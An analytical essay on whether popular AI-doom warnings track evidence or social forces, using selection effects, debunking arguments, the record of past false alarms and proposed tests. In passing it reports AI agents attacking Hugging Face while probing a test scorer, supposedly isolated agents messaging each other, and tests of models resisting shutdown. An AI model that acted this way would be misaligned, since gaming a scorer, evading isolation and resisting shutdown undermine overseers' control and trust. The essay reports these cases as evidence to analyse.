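Let true strength follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the noise be equally variable. Variances add, so apparent strength has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* reports that the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve are 5.015 standard deviations apart on average, which puts the highest about 2.51 above the mean. The most striking of 100 arguments will therefore have an apparent strength of about 3.5 on average (2.51 × 1.41).

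To correct for selection, Smith and Winkler pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand. In this model that means multiplying the apparent strength by:

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of noise ÷ spread of true strength)²)

When the spreads are equal, the factor is one half, so the argument that looks 3.5 units strong is on average only about 1.8 units strong, and the rest is noise. Someone who reassessed it with a fresh mind would, on average, score it at about 1.8.

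That is still stronger than about 96% of all arguments in the model, so a reader who dismissed the most popular argument because selection made it popular would be rejecting one of the better ones. But it would be a mistake to assume the argument is as strong as it appears.

When judgments of arguments are noisier, the most striking argument looks stronger but is weaker on average. If the noise is twice as variable as true strength, the most striking of 100 arguments looks about 5.6 units strong but is on average only 1.1. This matters when some claims are harder to check than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charitable projects, half well understood and half speculative. The two groups were equally good on average, but the estimates for the speculative projects had errors four times as large. A speculative project came top 93% of the time, and was usually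 the wrong choice. Claims about superintelligence are also hard to check, since nobody can run a trial on it, so the most striking arguments about AI will tend to be about superintelligence, including the arguments that it will cure every disease.

The correction is much easier to calculate in a model than to apply. No one has measured the spread of true strength or of noise among arguments about AI, and titotal warns that correcting with bad guesses could make matters worse. The bell curve is also an assumption. If a few arguments were vastly stronger than the rest, the most striking one would be more likely to deserve its reputation. Smith and Winkler (2007) later replaced some faulty simulation results, but the new ones again showed less disappointment when the options' true values were further apart.

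Arguments can also share an error. Many doom arguments assume that a highly capable system would pursue some goal single-mindedly. If that assumption is wrong, all of these arguments look stronger than they are, and picking the most striking one does little to make the error worse. Halving that argument's apparent strength wouldn't remove the error either, so someone has to examine the assumption itself.

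Critics have examined the best-known arguments for years, which may already have removed some of the noise. If so, halving the arguments' strength would correct for the same noise twice. titotal gives a similar warning about GiveWell, which ranks charities. GiveWell already multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to one experiment, and titotal thinks a further correction would be a mistake.

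### Popular reassurances

The most popular reassurances about AI have also been selected. People may repeat one because it is sound, or because it is comforting or funny, or because it makes doomers look silly. If the noise varies as much as before, the most striking of 100 reassurances will also appear 3.5 units strong when its actual strength is about 1.8.

Philosophers have put less effort into checking these arguments. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* says that scepticism about the danger has received little rigorous treatment in academic literature, and sets out three common arguments for it. One, a popular reply to doom narratives, is that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments on headlines. Even if it were true, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, not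 evidence that extinction is unlikely, since a real danger can distract people too.

If Sempere is right, the two sides haven't searched equally hard. Suppose the worried produce 100 arguments and the unworried produce ten, of the same average quality. The best of the ten will look about 2.2 units strong, compared with 3.5 for the best of the hundred. Shrinking both by half narrows the gap to 1.1 versus 1.8. The remaining gap is real, because 100 attempts tend to turn up a better argument than ten. But it reflects how many people looked, and it would appear even if AI were harmless.

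### Debunking the belief

The claim that social forces debunk AI doom goes further than any of this. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives arguments of this kind a standard form, which for this case runs roughly:

1. **Causal premise:** Social forces explain why people believe that AI may kill everyone.
2. **Epistemic premise:** Those forces are off track, meaning that they don't lead people towards the truth.
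3. **Conclusion:** The belief is unjustified.

Kahane's simplest example of an off-track process is tossing a coin to decide what to believe. In another, a mother admires whatever her son does, and would admire the opposite just as much.

To debunk a belief, the causal premise has to show that off-track causes explain it without help from anything that tracks the truth. Showing that an off-track cause played some part isn't enough, because such causes play some part in every belief. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, and that this is no reason to doubt relativity. He also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx got his views on alienation from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease did start Marx thinking, it may only have drawn his attention to something he had other reasons to believe, or he may have found good reasons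 later and kept the belief because of them.

Many people probably first heard of AI doom because it was frightening. But the causal premise holds only if they also kept believing it because it was frightening. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines influenced belief somewhat, but far too little to explain it completely.

Some participants in the debate clearly give reasons and respond to other people's. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection among AI systems would give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich disputed this in *The Selfish Machine?* Three biologists and AI researchers then defended the worry in a scientific journal, and Boudry replied to them in *What Does AI Want?* This exchange doesn't prove that reasons produced anyone's belief, because people can also make up reasons for what they already wanted to think.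 Kahane calls this rationalisation, and it is hard to detect from the outside. If a believer became less worried after losing an argument, that would be good evidence against rationalisation.

The epistemic premise looks easier to defend. At Upworthy, gloomier headlines got more clicks even though the underlying facts were the same, which is a very clear case of an influence that doesn't track truth. But the effect was small, and it was on clicks, not beliefs.

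To debunk belief in AI doom by pointing to its social causes, someone would need a cause that explains most of the belief and has nothing to do with whether it is true. Nobody has yet measured one. A narrow cause, such as a taste for gloomy headlines, is plainly unrelated to the truth but explains little of why people believe in AI doom. A broad cause, such as "the media" or "the culture of AI research", might explain most of it, but includes reporters who check facts, critics who publish rebuttals and engineers who see what the models do. Those people sometimes get things wrong, but their judgments are more accurate than chance.

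Popularity can still be weak evidence of truth when people have an appetite for alarm. If that appetite leaves the likelihood ratio at 1.5, a narrative is 1.5 times as likely to become popular if it is true as if it is false. Kahane thinks that when an influence that doesn't track the truth explains only part of a set of beliefs, we should trust those beliefs proportionally less. For AI doom, that might mean lowering the probability from 31% to 14%, which a reader could easily mistake for a refutation.

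### Where debunking works best

Kahane is mainly interested in moral beliefs, where arguments often end in an intuition that people can't defend further. He thinks a belief's origins matter most at that point, because there is nothing else left to examine. But much of the case for AI doom can still be examined directly. Researchers can test whether models resist being switched off, and philosophers can look for gaps in the loss-of-control argument.

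A debunking argument could undermine a person's estimate of the risk without weakening their reasons for worrying. Someone may explain carefully why AI might escape control, yet have no argument for putting the chance of extinction at 10% instead of 2% or 40% beyond a feeling that it is about right. The people around them could easily have shaped that feeling.

Explaining why people hold a view can also weaken consensus as evidence for it. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on attitudes that evolution explains. Parfit says that since we would all have such an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified. In other words, the likelihood ratio is 1. Kahane also mentions philosophers' agreement that a famous thought experiment refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Many undergraduates don't find the thought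 experiment convincing, but few of them become philosophers. If people who find AI doom implausible rarely go into AI safety, agreement among AI safety researchers is weak evidence for the same reason.

Debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute. People who build AI or own shares in AI companies want it to be safe, and people don't like to think about their children dying. None of these wishes depends on whether AI is dangerous. If social forces explained belief and disbelief equally well, neither side would be justified, and the reader would have no new reason to favor either. Kahane adds that anyone who uses an off-track influence against an opponent should first check that it hasn't shaped their own view. For example, an essay arguing that the attention economy has misled doomers must also compete for attention.

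### Dreams and opinion polls

Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't show that AI is safe. Concluding that a belief is false because of its origin is the usual form of the genetic fallacy. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, someone says that a senator's reasons must be faulty because she got her idea from a dream, but the dream is irrelevant if the reasons are good.

The mistake can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it loses her donations. We might admire her courage, but it wouldn't make her position right. Coxon's lost Anthropic shares are a good reason to think he meant what he wrote, but they don't show that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off.

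A belief's origins matter when they connect it with the facts. If someone believes the cat is on the mat because they are looking at it in good light, that is an excellent reason to think the belief true. It is much harder to argue from a belief's origins that it is false. Klement says that a magic eight ball, a toy that answers questions at random, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so asking one is a bad method that often gives true answers. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would need to show that it came from a process that is wrong more often than right. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, consider arguments that religious belief comes from such a process. A sceptic who thinks the alarm itself shows that AI is safe would likewise need a reason to expect more alarm about safe technologies than about dangerous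 ones.

Klement describes another case in which origins matter, and it suits the social-forces claim best. People often argue that a belief is true because others hold it. They might say that so many insiders are frightened that there must be something to fear. That is an inference to the best explanation, and anyone can challenge it by offering a better one. In Klement's example, a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store is probably going to buy something, but not if he is also wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. Similarly, news that Coxon had a publicist and friends who were ready to repost him changes the best explanation for the size of his audience.

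So a sceptic commits no fallacy by answering "a hundred million people saw it" with "frightening posts spread". That reply defeats only the argument from popularity. It doesn't weaken the loss-of-control argument, which doesn't depend on how many people believe it.

### Checking an argument and taking it on trust

How much this should matter to readers depends on what their belief is based on. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little trust, but a liar can still give a valid argument, and anyone can check it without knowing who wrote it. Coxon's account of what people building AI believe is testimony, so how much to trust it depends on his honesty, his motives and his access to those people. The quality of the loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

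Suppose one reader believes in AI doom because everyone online seems to, and another because she worked through the argument and found no weak step. If both learned that posts about AI doom spread equally well whether or not they are true, the first should go back to whatever he thought before, but the second would have no reason to change her mind, because she wasn't relying on how widely the posts spread.

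Few people are as independent as she is, though. She can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise is that nobody knows how to make a very capable system pursue the goals its makers intended. Unless she does that research herself, she has to take someone's word for it. Most people who say they have checked the case for AI doom, or the case against it, have checked part of it and trusted others for the rest. How reliable the rest is still depends on who those others are and what they gain.

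A person's own checking of an argument may also be unreliable. Klement considers a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem. She has reason to believe it if she usually gets proofs right, but reason to doubt it if she finished this one exhausted or under pressure to publish, even though every line looks correct to her. Someone who checks the case for AI doom while working for a group that campaigns on it, or while holding shares in an AI company, has a similar reason to doubt their own checking. The obvious remedy is to ask someone with different incentives to look for mistakes.

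## How past warnings of catastrophe turned out

Someone who can't evaluate the case for AI doom, and doesn't know whose evaluation to trust, can still ask how earlier warnings of catastrophe turned out. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply." Three days after Coxon's post, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared his warning to a 1970 forecast of mass starvation and a 1977 warning that the world could run out of oil. The editorial board wrote that it would be concerned if it hadn't already heard "countless predictions" of this kind.

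The argument is that earlier popular alarms proved wrong, so this one probably will too. Arguing from experience is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on whether the listed alarms did prove wrong. The editorial's list includes nuclear winter, for example, which scientists predicted would follow a nuclear war. There has been no such war since, so the prediction has not been tested.

### Famine, computers and the ozone layer

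Sceptics' favourite example is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The book was a bestseller, and Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's late-night show 20 times, according to The Western Journal's *Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb' Failure Shows the Dangers of Scientific Alarmism*.

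Famines killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere over the next two decades, but far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted. He had also said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). He couldn't credit his warning with preventing the rise, because he had said that nothing could. New wheat varieties were also already producing record harvests in India the year his book came out.

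According to the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), Ehrlich's false alarm inspired population-control programmes that sterilised millions of people, often by coercion. His reputation among scientists survived, and Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complains that a leading scientific journal called him a "visionary" after his death.

One of Ehrlich's best-known failures was partly bad luck. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. They became cheaper, and he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. But commodity prices were at a peak in 1980, and even RealClearMarkets' scathing *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) concedes that he would have done much better with a bet from 1970 to 1980.

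The millennium bug was a real fault in many older programs, which stored years as two digits and so would read 2000 as 1900. Predictions ranged from wrong bills to the collapse of society, and in January 1999 TIME put "The End of the World!?!" on its cover. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. One exception was a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got incorrect results from Down's syndrome screening.

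People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. Countries and small firms that had done little to prepare also had few problems, which suggests that the worst predictions were wrong. But some of them had few computers, and others used software that its makers had already fixed. The popular alarm included both programmers who correctly warned about the fault and people who stockpiled food for the end of civilisation, who were probably wrong.

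The danger to the ozone layer is much less in doubt. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. American shoppers had cut back sharply on aerosols even before the government banned most of them in 1978. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to cut CFCs in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering. We know the danger was real because some of the damage happened before the world acted.

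### Nuclear war and asbestos

In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would have died out, returned to barbarism or united under a single government. None of these happened. Many people shared the fear behind his prediction, and in November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest.

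The absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that the danger was small. Two months before the film, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov correctly guessed that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false. If the chance of nuclear war since 1951 had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 75 years without one would have been 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. So 75 years without a nuclear war favour the lower estimate by only about two to one.

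The earlier fear that another great war would destroy civilisation is also hard to judge as right or wrong. The war came seven years after Baldwin's speech to parliament and killed tens of millions of people, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor credits some of the worriers with foreseeing the bombing of cities, although they overestimated how much it would achieve.

Asbestos caused a slow disaster with very little popular alarm. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was harming workers. Britain introduced dust controls in some factories in 1931 and didn't ban the last type of asbestos in use until 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

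The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes of case studies on past warnings. The agency says that only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary action. It set out to study warnings that authorities had missed, so this figure doesn't show how often authorities heed warnings. The first volume contained no false alarms. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples but found none suitable.

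### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, describes a more thorough search for false alarms. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from a few works by writers such as Steve Milloy, who also wrote The Western Journal's article on Ehrlich.

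Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence established with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't there. Only four of the 88 cases met both criteria: the American government's 1976 plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, its warning labels on saccharin, its reluctance to allow irradiated food, and its 1971 decision to have farmers plant extra maize in case a blight ruined the harvest again.

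The swine flu case shows how sensible a false alarm can look at the time. Twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic flu, and one died. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines, and about 40 million people were vaccinated, which led to some deaths. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner think it still isn't obvious that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

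Of the other cases, about a third were real risks and another third were still uncertain. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on, cases where critics had considered only one of several possible harms, and cases where removing one risk would have created another.

Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but Hansen and Tickner's count leaves out some popular false alarms, so it doesn't show that 95% of alarms are justified. One of these is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which put British parents off vaccinating their children. The count excludes it because no authority withdrew the vaccine, and excludes the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer for the same reason. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but an estimate of how often popular fears come true should include both.

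A "real risk" may also be much smaller than the alarm about it. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, but the 1996 government assessment they cite found no known harm to most American forests.

Some of the verdicts are also old. The 88 cases come from an earlier paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), when the question of whether mobile phones were harmful was still unresolved. In 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so that case now looks more like a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their evidence better supports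 a narrower conclusion, that critics of regulation are often too quick to call a danger imaginary.

### Why there is no base rate

Sceptics need a base rate, the share of similar warnings that came true. This is hard to estimate, partly because a warning can look false because people acted on it. If the world had phased out CFCs a decade earlier, there might have been no ozone hole, and Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs might now be counted as a false alarm.

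This makes popular warnings in particular look worse than they are, since people are more likely to act on a danger they have heard about. Suppose half of popular warnings are true, compared with a fifth of obscure ones, and people prevent four in five of the disasters they have heard about and none of the others. Then only 10% of popular warnings would visibly come true, compared with 20% of obscure ones. Popular warnings would seem less reliable even though they were two and a half times as likely to be true.

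Almost anyone who predicts a catastrophe that doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. The claim is credible only if people took steps that could have worked and there is separate evidence that the danger was real. Molina and Rowland's warning meets both conditions.

Another problem is that the past warnings people remember aren't a random sample. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the human population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revived the forecast a month before the date, and *Scientists Predicted Doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) did so on the day. The forecast made a good story because it was wildly wrong and the date fell on Friday the 13th. If von Foerster had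 given a range of years and been roughly right, few journalists would have had a reason to mention him in 2026.

Warnings of human extinction are harder to judge by their record, because nobody would survive to look back on a correct one. Anyone able to check will find that every past warning failed, whether such warnings are nearly always false or quite often true. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* gives the base rate for human extinction as zero but calls this "only of mild comfort". Some philosophers think our survival is still some evidence that the risk was low. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he can reasonably suspect that they weren't trying to hit him, even though he wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they had killed him.

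But survival would be weak evidence even without this problem. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander (2023) considers one group that gives AI a 3% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100 and another that gives it 0.4%. The first group gives humanity a 97% chance of surviving and the second gives it 99.6%, so reaching 2100 safely would favour the second group by a ratio of only 1.03.

### The coffeepocalypse

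People argue against AI doom by citing old panics, including ones that weren't about the end of the world. According to algon33 in *The doomers were right*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. Alexander calls this kind of reasoning the "coffeepocalypse" argument, which holds that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine.

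He first answers that people have also worried about things that did happen. He then looks for a better version of the argument. Perhaps the point is that new technologies rarely go wrong, but people also make the argument using overpopulation as the example, and that isn't a technology. Perhaps the point is that the world never ends, but nobody thought coffee would end it. Or the argument might just be a reminder that worriers can be wrong, which hardly anyone denies.

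Alexander takes more seriously the idea that the coffee example is meant to remind readers of a long list of other needless panics. But tobacco and leaded petrol can remind them of a list of dangers that people took too lightly, and nobody has shown which list is longer. He adds that we learn almost nothing from an example that someone went looking for to support their case, and admits that he once liked a similar argument for his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

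Even the warnings about coffee are hard to classify as right or wrong. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. algon33 argues that other mocked warnings were partly right too, since machines did put textile workers out of work, but thinks the benefits outweighed the harm, which nobody could say about extinction.

Defenders of base rates have a good reply to Alexander. They claim that people tend to overestimate new threats, not that new things never cause harm, and coffee only illustrates this. Tobacco and leaded petrol are hand-picked examples too, so they can't refute a claim about what usually happens. A reader who can't judge arguments about superintelligence can sensibly start with the record of popular, expert-backed warnings that named a worldwide catastrophe and a date. Neither Ehrlich's famines nor any of Bertrand Russell's three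 futures happened by the predicted date.

Suppose somebody compiled 20 warnings of this kind and all of them had failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives

chance next time = 1 ÷ (number of failures + 2)

which is 1/22, or about 4.5%. That is less than half the median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey, but still a frightening chance of extinction. It would take 998 failures to bring it down to one in a thousand. The rule also treats all the warnings as alike, which is exactly what the two sides dispute.

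For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 worried about it. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups appealed to the past, but a base rate can't settle which of these precedents AI resembles.

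Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, suggest that legitimate concerns come with solutions people can act on, which might help separate true alarms from false ones. The millennium bug had such a solution, since anyone could set a computer's clock forward, see what broke and fix it. But Ehrlich also proposed a solution, compulsory population control, and the famines he predicted never came.

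### Warnings that hardly anyone heard

The evidence lacks a comparison with unpopular warnings, which could show that popular warnings were either more or less likely to be true. Suppose a historian finds that 16 of 20 popular warnings were false. If 76 of 80 unpopular warnings were also false, popular warnings were four times as likely to be true (20% compared with 5%). If only 56 of the 80 were false, popular warnings were less likely to be true (20% compared with 30%).

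The unpopular warnings we know about are a poor sample. We remember Lucy Deane because she was right. Other inspectors presumably worried about dusts that turned out to be harmless, but nobody writes histories of those warnings. If we compare famous failures such as Ehrlich's with neglected successes such as Deane's, popular warnings will seem more likely to be false, whether or not they are.

Popular warnings can be badly wrong, as Ehrlich's was, or right, as Molina and Rowland's was, and asbestos killed people for decades without much public alarm. So a warning's popularity neither proves nor disproves the danger. We can't yet tell from past alarms whether popularity is weak evidence for the danger or against it.

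## How to test whether a warning's popularity follows the evidence

Past alarms are hard to study because nobody can now measure how many people heard, for example, Lucy Deane's warning. The alarm about AI is ongoing, so researchers can measure its popularity and run experiments. The table shows which results from five tests would favour each explanation. If both are partly right, the results should fall in between.

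| Test | Expected if popularity follows the evidence | Expected if social forces drive popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over time | Talk of extinction jumps after AI systems do something dangerous | It jumps after resignations, books and interviews, whatever the systems are doing |
| Matched dangers | Among equally frightening dangers, the likelier ones are more popular | Equally frightening dangers are about equally popular |
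| Reworded findings | People share strong findings more than weak ones | People share frightening wording more, however weak the finding |
| Judges rewarded for accuracy | Careful forecasters are about as worried as the public | Careful forecasters are much less worried than the public |
| Dated predictions | Popular forecasts do at least as well as obscure ones | Popular forecasts do worse, and their authors keep moving the date |

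### An attack and a resignation

The simplest test is to count how many articles, searches and posts mention human extinction from AI each day, and check what happened just before each jump. The summer of 2026 suits this test well because evidence and publicity arrived on different dates. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report. On August 26 METR published an investigation that found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Coxon's post on September 8 added much less about what AI systems had done. If popularity follows the evidence, talk of extinction should have jumped more in July and August than in September.

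Some rise was reasonable, because the attack supports part of the loss-of-control argument. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. People who make the argument expect this kind of damage, done in pursuit of a narrow goal and without malice. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days and OpenAI moved to contain the agents, so the attack is much weaker evidence that people couldn't stop a more capable system. Suppose a reader put the chance that AI will escape human control at 10%, and thinks such an attack is twice as likely if it will as if it won't. The reader's estimate should then rise to about 18%.

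The available polls can't show whether the attack or the resignation worried people more, because Jain's poll came before both events and the others came after both. A pollster who had repeated Jain's question in mid-August could have separated the two effects.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that p(doom) estimates now drive public debate and policy attention more than ever, although they are no more rigorous than in 2024. If so, attention has grown faster than the quality of the estimates. But the claim about attention is the impression of two critics of these estimates and isn't based on a count. A break-in can also be good evidence even if nobody knows how to turn it into a probability.

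To compare attention with danger, researchers also need a running measure of the danger. One candidate is a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, launched three days after Coxon's post. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that several language models estimate the chance of various catastrophes almost in real time. If attention soared in a week when these estimates barely moved, that would suggest that publicity drove the attention.

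However, the models may draw on the same news as everyone else, so a wave of alarming articles could push up both lines on the graph. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but nobody has shown that they do as well on conditional ones, such as what the winner's policies would do to the stock market. Questions about human extinction differ even more from the ones they are known to answer well.

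The biggest difficulty with this test is that evidence and publicity cause each other. Coxon's thread cites the Hugging Face attack, and an activist with a warning would sensibly announce it when AI is already in the news. A jump in the warning's popularity in September could therefore be a delayed effect of events in July. One summer can't settle this, so researchers would need dozens of incidents, including serious ones that got little coverage and trivial ones that got a lot.

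### Gray goo, black holes and viruses

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with more energy than the collider's collisions for billions of years without destroying it. The feared outcome is as destructive as any in an AI doom narrative, but the evidence for it is far weaker. If fear alone made stories popular, the black hole story and AI doom narratives should be about equally popular.

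A proper version of this test needs more than one comparison. Researchers could describe 20 dangers in the same number of words, have one group rate how frightening each is, and have forecasters estimate how likely each is. They could then pair dangers rated equally frightening but differing in probability, and check which of each pair gets more news coverage and more searches. By luck alone, the likelier danger would be more popular in about five of ten pairs, and in nine or more only about 1% of the time.

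The few cases we have give mixed support to the idea that a warning's popularity follows the evidence. According to Landau-Taylor, collider accidents and gray goo never caused much public anxiety, but neither did engineered pandemics, which many experts take seriously. AI fits the idea, since participants in the forecasting contest that Alexander describes in *The extinction tournament* thought it more likely to cause extinction than the other hazards they considered.

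The forecasters' estimates might be a result of AI's popularity, though. If Sempere is right that a community has spent years refining the case for AI danger, forecasters will have read more good arguments about AI than about gray goo. AI also differs from the other dangers in ways unrelated to fear or evidence, such as being something people use at work, and even careful pairing wouldn't remove that difference.

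### One finding in four versions

An experiment can avoid these problems by varying the fear and the evidence separately. Suppose a laboratory tests whether an AI model resists being switched off. In a strong version of the finding, the model resists in 60 of 100 trials and a second laboratory gets the same result. In a weak version, it resists in two of 100 and nobody has repeated the test. Researchers write up each version once in plain language and once in frightening language, put one of the four at random into each participant's news feed, and record who shares it. With made-up results, the sharing rates might look like this:

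| | Plain wording | Frightening wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strong finding | 4% | 6% |
| Weak finding | 2% | 5% |

In this example, participants are twice as likely to share the strong finding as the weak one when the wording is plain, but only 1.2 times as likely when it is frightening. The frightening wording increases sharing of both findings, but more so for the weak one, so sharing becomes a worse guide to the strength of the evidence.

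The existing headline trials can't show this, because neither Upworthy's editors nor Hoes and Gilardi varied the strength of the evidence.

Participants might also share both findings equally because they can't tell which is stronger, even though they would prefer to share only strong ones. Equal sharing would then reflect a lack of skill rather than a taste for alarm. Paying some participants to pick out the strong finding would show whether they can. People who know they are in a study may also read more carefully than they normally do on their phones.

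Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI risk, but one survey measured how much hearing the argument changes people's views. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book to about 180 people at Harvard, then discussed counterarguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who filled in an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

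Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose from bands such as 40–60%, so a few people crossing a boundary could shift the median by a whole band. The average rose from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher estimate and two gave a lower one.

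This pattern alone can't show whether the argument was good. A good argument should move newcomers most because experts have already heard it, but a bad argument from a good speaker would also move newcomers most because they don't know what is wrong with it. Kestin raised objections, which may be why the two experts became less worried, or their answers may just have varied by chance.

The survey also had no comparison group, and Soares helped write it up. Forty people answered only the first set of questions. If they left unimpressed, the remaining respondents would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. A better experiment would randomly send half of the audience to another room to hear an equally skilled speaker explain why AI won't kill anyone. If both halves moved equally towards the view they heard, we would learn that talks can persuade people of either view, but very little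 about AI.

### Forecasters with a reason to be right

People who post about AI doom can gain followers whether or not they are right. Forecasting tournaments are meant to reward accuracy. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. They discussed the questions in teams and competed for money. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters.

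The superforecasters had less of a professional stake in AI being dangerous than the AI experts did, and were about eight times less worried. The organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups' views together, but it didn't. At first sight, both findings support the social explanation.

Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so for long-range questions the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This works well if participants expect each other to look for the truth. But if they expect each other to give a respectable, moderate number, the scoring rewards them for giving one too, which creates a social force within the tournament. The reading material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so participants knew what number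 would seem respectable.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the participants' near-term predictions on the 38 of 172 questions that have answers. The superforecasters and the experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Across four questions, on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

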